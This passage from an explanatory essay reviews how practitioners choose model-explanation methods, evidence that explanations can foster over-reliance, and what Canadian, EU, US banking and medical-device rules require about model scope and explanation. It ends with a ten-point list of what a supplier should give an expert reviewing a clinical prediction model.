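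People do not choose these tools very carefully. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53 percent of respondents picked a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47 percent partly because it was popular. Only 29 percent mentioned rigorous research behind it. To evaluate an explanation, 44 percent compared it with expert knowledge, which is a bad test of faithfulness. An accurate explanation of the pneumonia model would fail this test because physicians know that asthma is dangerous, while one with made-up but sensible reasons would pass.

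There is also evidence that explanations can make people rely too much on a model. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a 2021 study in which clinicians choosing antidepressant treatments picked the right one significantly less often when they received wrong recommendations with simple explanations. This supports Ghassemi and colleagues on individual decisions, but it is weaker evidence about an expert who inspects a whole model before anyone uses it. The law firm's summary also warns more generally that explanations do not necessarily help operators recognise when a system is unsuited to a situation, which is one of the inferences that Shen and colleagues hoped for.

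For tabular data, a hospital has little reason to accept a black box if a readable model predicts equally well, though it still has to test the readable one. For images and text, validation has to rely more on tests, and inspection is most useful for choosing which tests to run, as with the X-ray markers.

### What current rules require

Canada's directive comes closest to requiring a global explanation. According to the text quoted by Shen and colleagues, departments must publish a plain-language description of how the components of higher-impact systems work. This description is meant for the public and can be much less detailed than a set of curves. The directive does not specifically require departments to state the cases for which the model is unreliable.

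The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive also requires expert review for systems at the second of four impact levels and above. The 2023 version calls for at least one qualified expert, or two at the highest level. The Government of Canada's (2025) guide to these reviews describes them as an assessment of the department's impact assessment and supporting documents, so a reviewer could complete one without examining the model. But the directive gives the government the right to access and test proprietary systems when an audit or investigation requires it, and to authorise outsiders to do so.

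The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. An earlier draft, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments test models for accuracy as well as bias. It also proposed that they record complaints and cases in which staff overrule the system, and use these records to find faults. An expert could use such records to see where a model's limits are.

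For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier's instructions to state the system's scope, including its intended purpose, its accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use could create risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its capacities and limitations, and can disregard or override its output. The supplier must describe the system's general logic in technical documentation for the authorities, but does not have to give the buyer a global explanation. Article 10 also covers assumptions about what the data measure, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, which could help an expert find mislabelled outcomes or coding faults.

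These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The EU's data protection supervisor also warns, in a report on automated decisions, that just adding a person to oversee the process is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

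US bank regulators require neither a global explanation nor a statement of scope. In April 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a text that sets no enforceable standards. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They mention interpretability measures as one option for checking a model's design, and they expect sound validation to identify a model's limitations and clarify its appropriate use. A bank that buys a model should understand its design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

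The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on how banks use AI.

Medical-device regulators emphasize scope more than explanation. In *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), the US, Canadian and British regulators set out ten guiding principles. One is that users should have clear information about a device's intended use, its performance in relevant patient groups, its training and test data, acceptable inputs and known limitations. The principles do not require a description of how the model computes its output, and they are not legally binding.

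### What a supplier would have to provide

Even a supplier who followed all of these rules could leave out much of what an expert needs. The World Economic Forum's guidelines, as quoted by Shen and colleagues, suggest asking bidders about the training data, the type of learning and any known biases. To infer hidden confounders, non-causal behaviour and limits of applicability, an expert would need more:

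1. **The model's behaviour.** For a readable model, this means every curve, rule and pair term. For a black box, it means permission to run any number of invented cases, along with a surrogate and its fit for each group of patients.
2. **The data behind each curve.** The expert needs the number of training patients at each value, error bars, and the codes for normal, missing and filled-in values.
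3. **The origin of the records.** The supplier should explain who got into the dataset and who did not, when staff took each measurement, and how they defined the outcome.
4. **The care that patients received.** This includes treatments that depended on an input, the thresholds doctors used, and known influences on treatment or outcome that the data do not record.
5. **The intended decision.** The expert has to know what users will do with a high or low score, and how this would change the care that patients in the training data received.
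6. **Errors on outside data.** The supplier should report them by hospital, period and patient group, with the number of patients in each, and list the groups that nobody has tested.
7. **A history of repairs.** It should include the original curves, the inputs that developers dropped, and the reason for each change, because a repaired curve may no longer show the original problem.
8. **Other models that fit equally well.** If the developers chose between several, the expert should see where the curves differ and how the developers made their choice.
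9. **Access to people and records.** The expert should be able to question the staff who maintain the database and have them check a sample of the original charts.
10. **Notice of changes.** The supplier should provide all of this again after retraining the model, and the hospital should tell the expert if it plans a new use.
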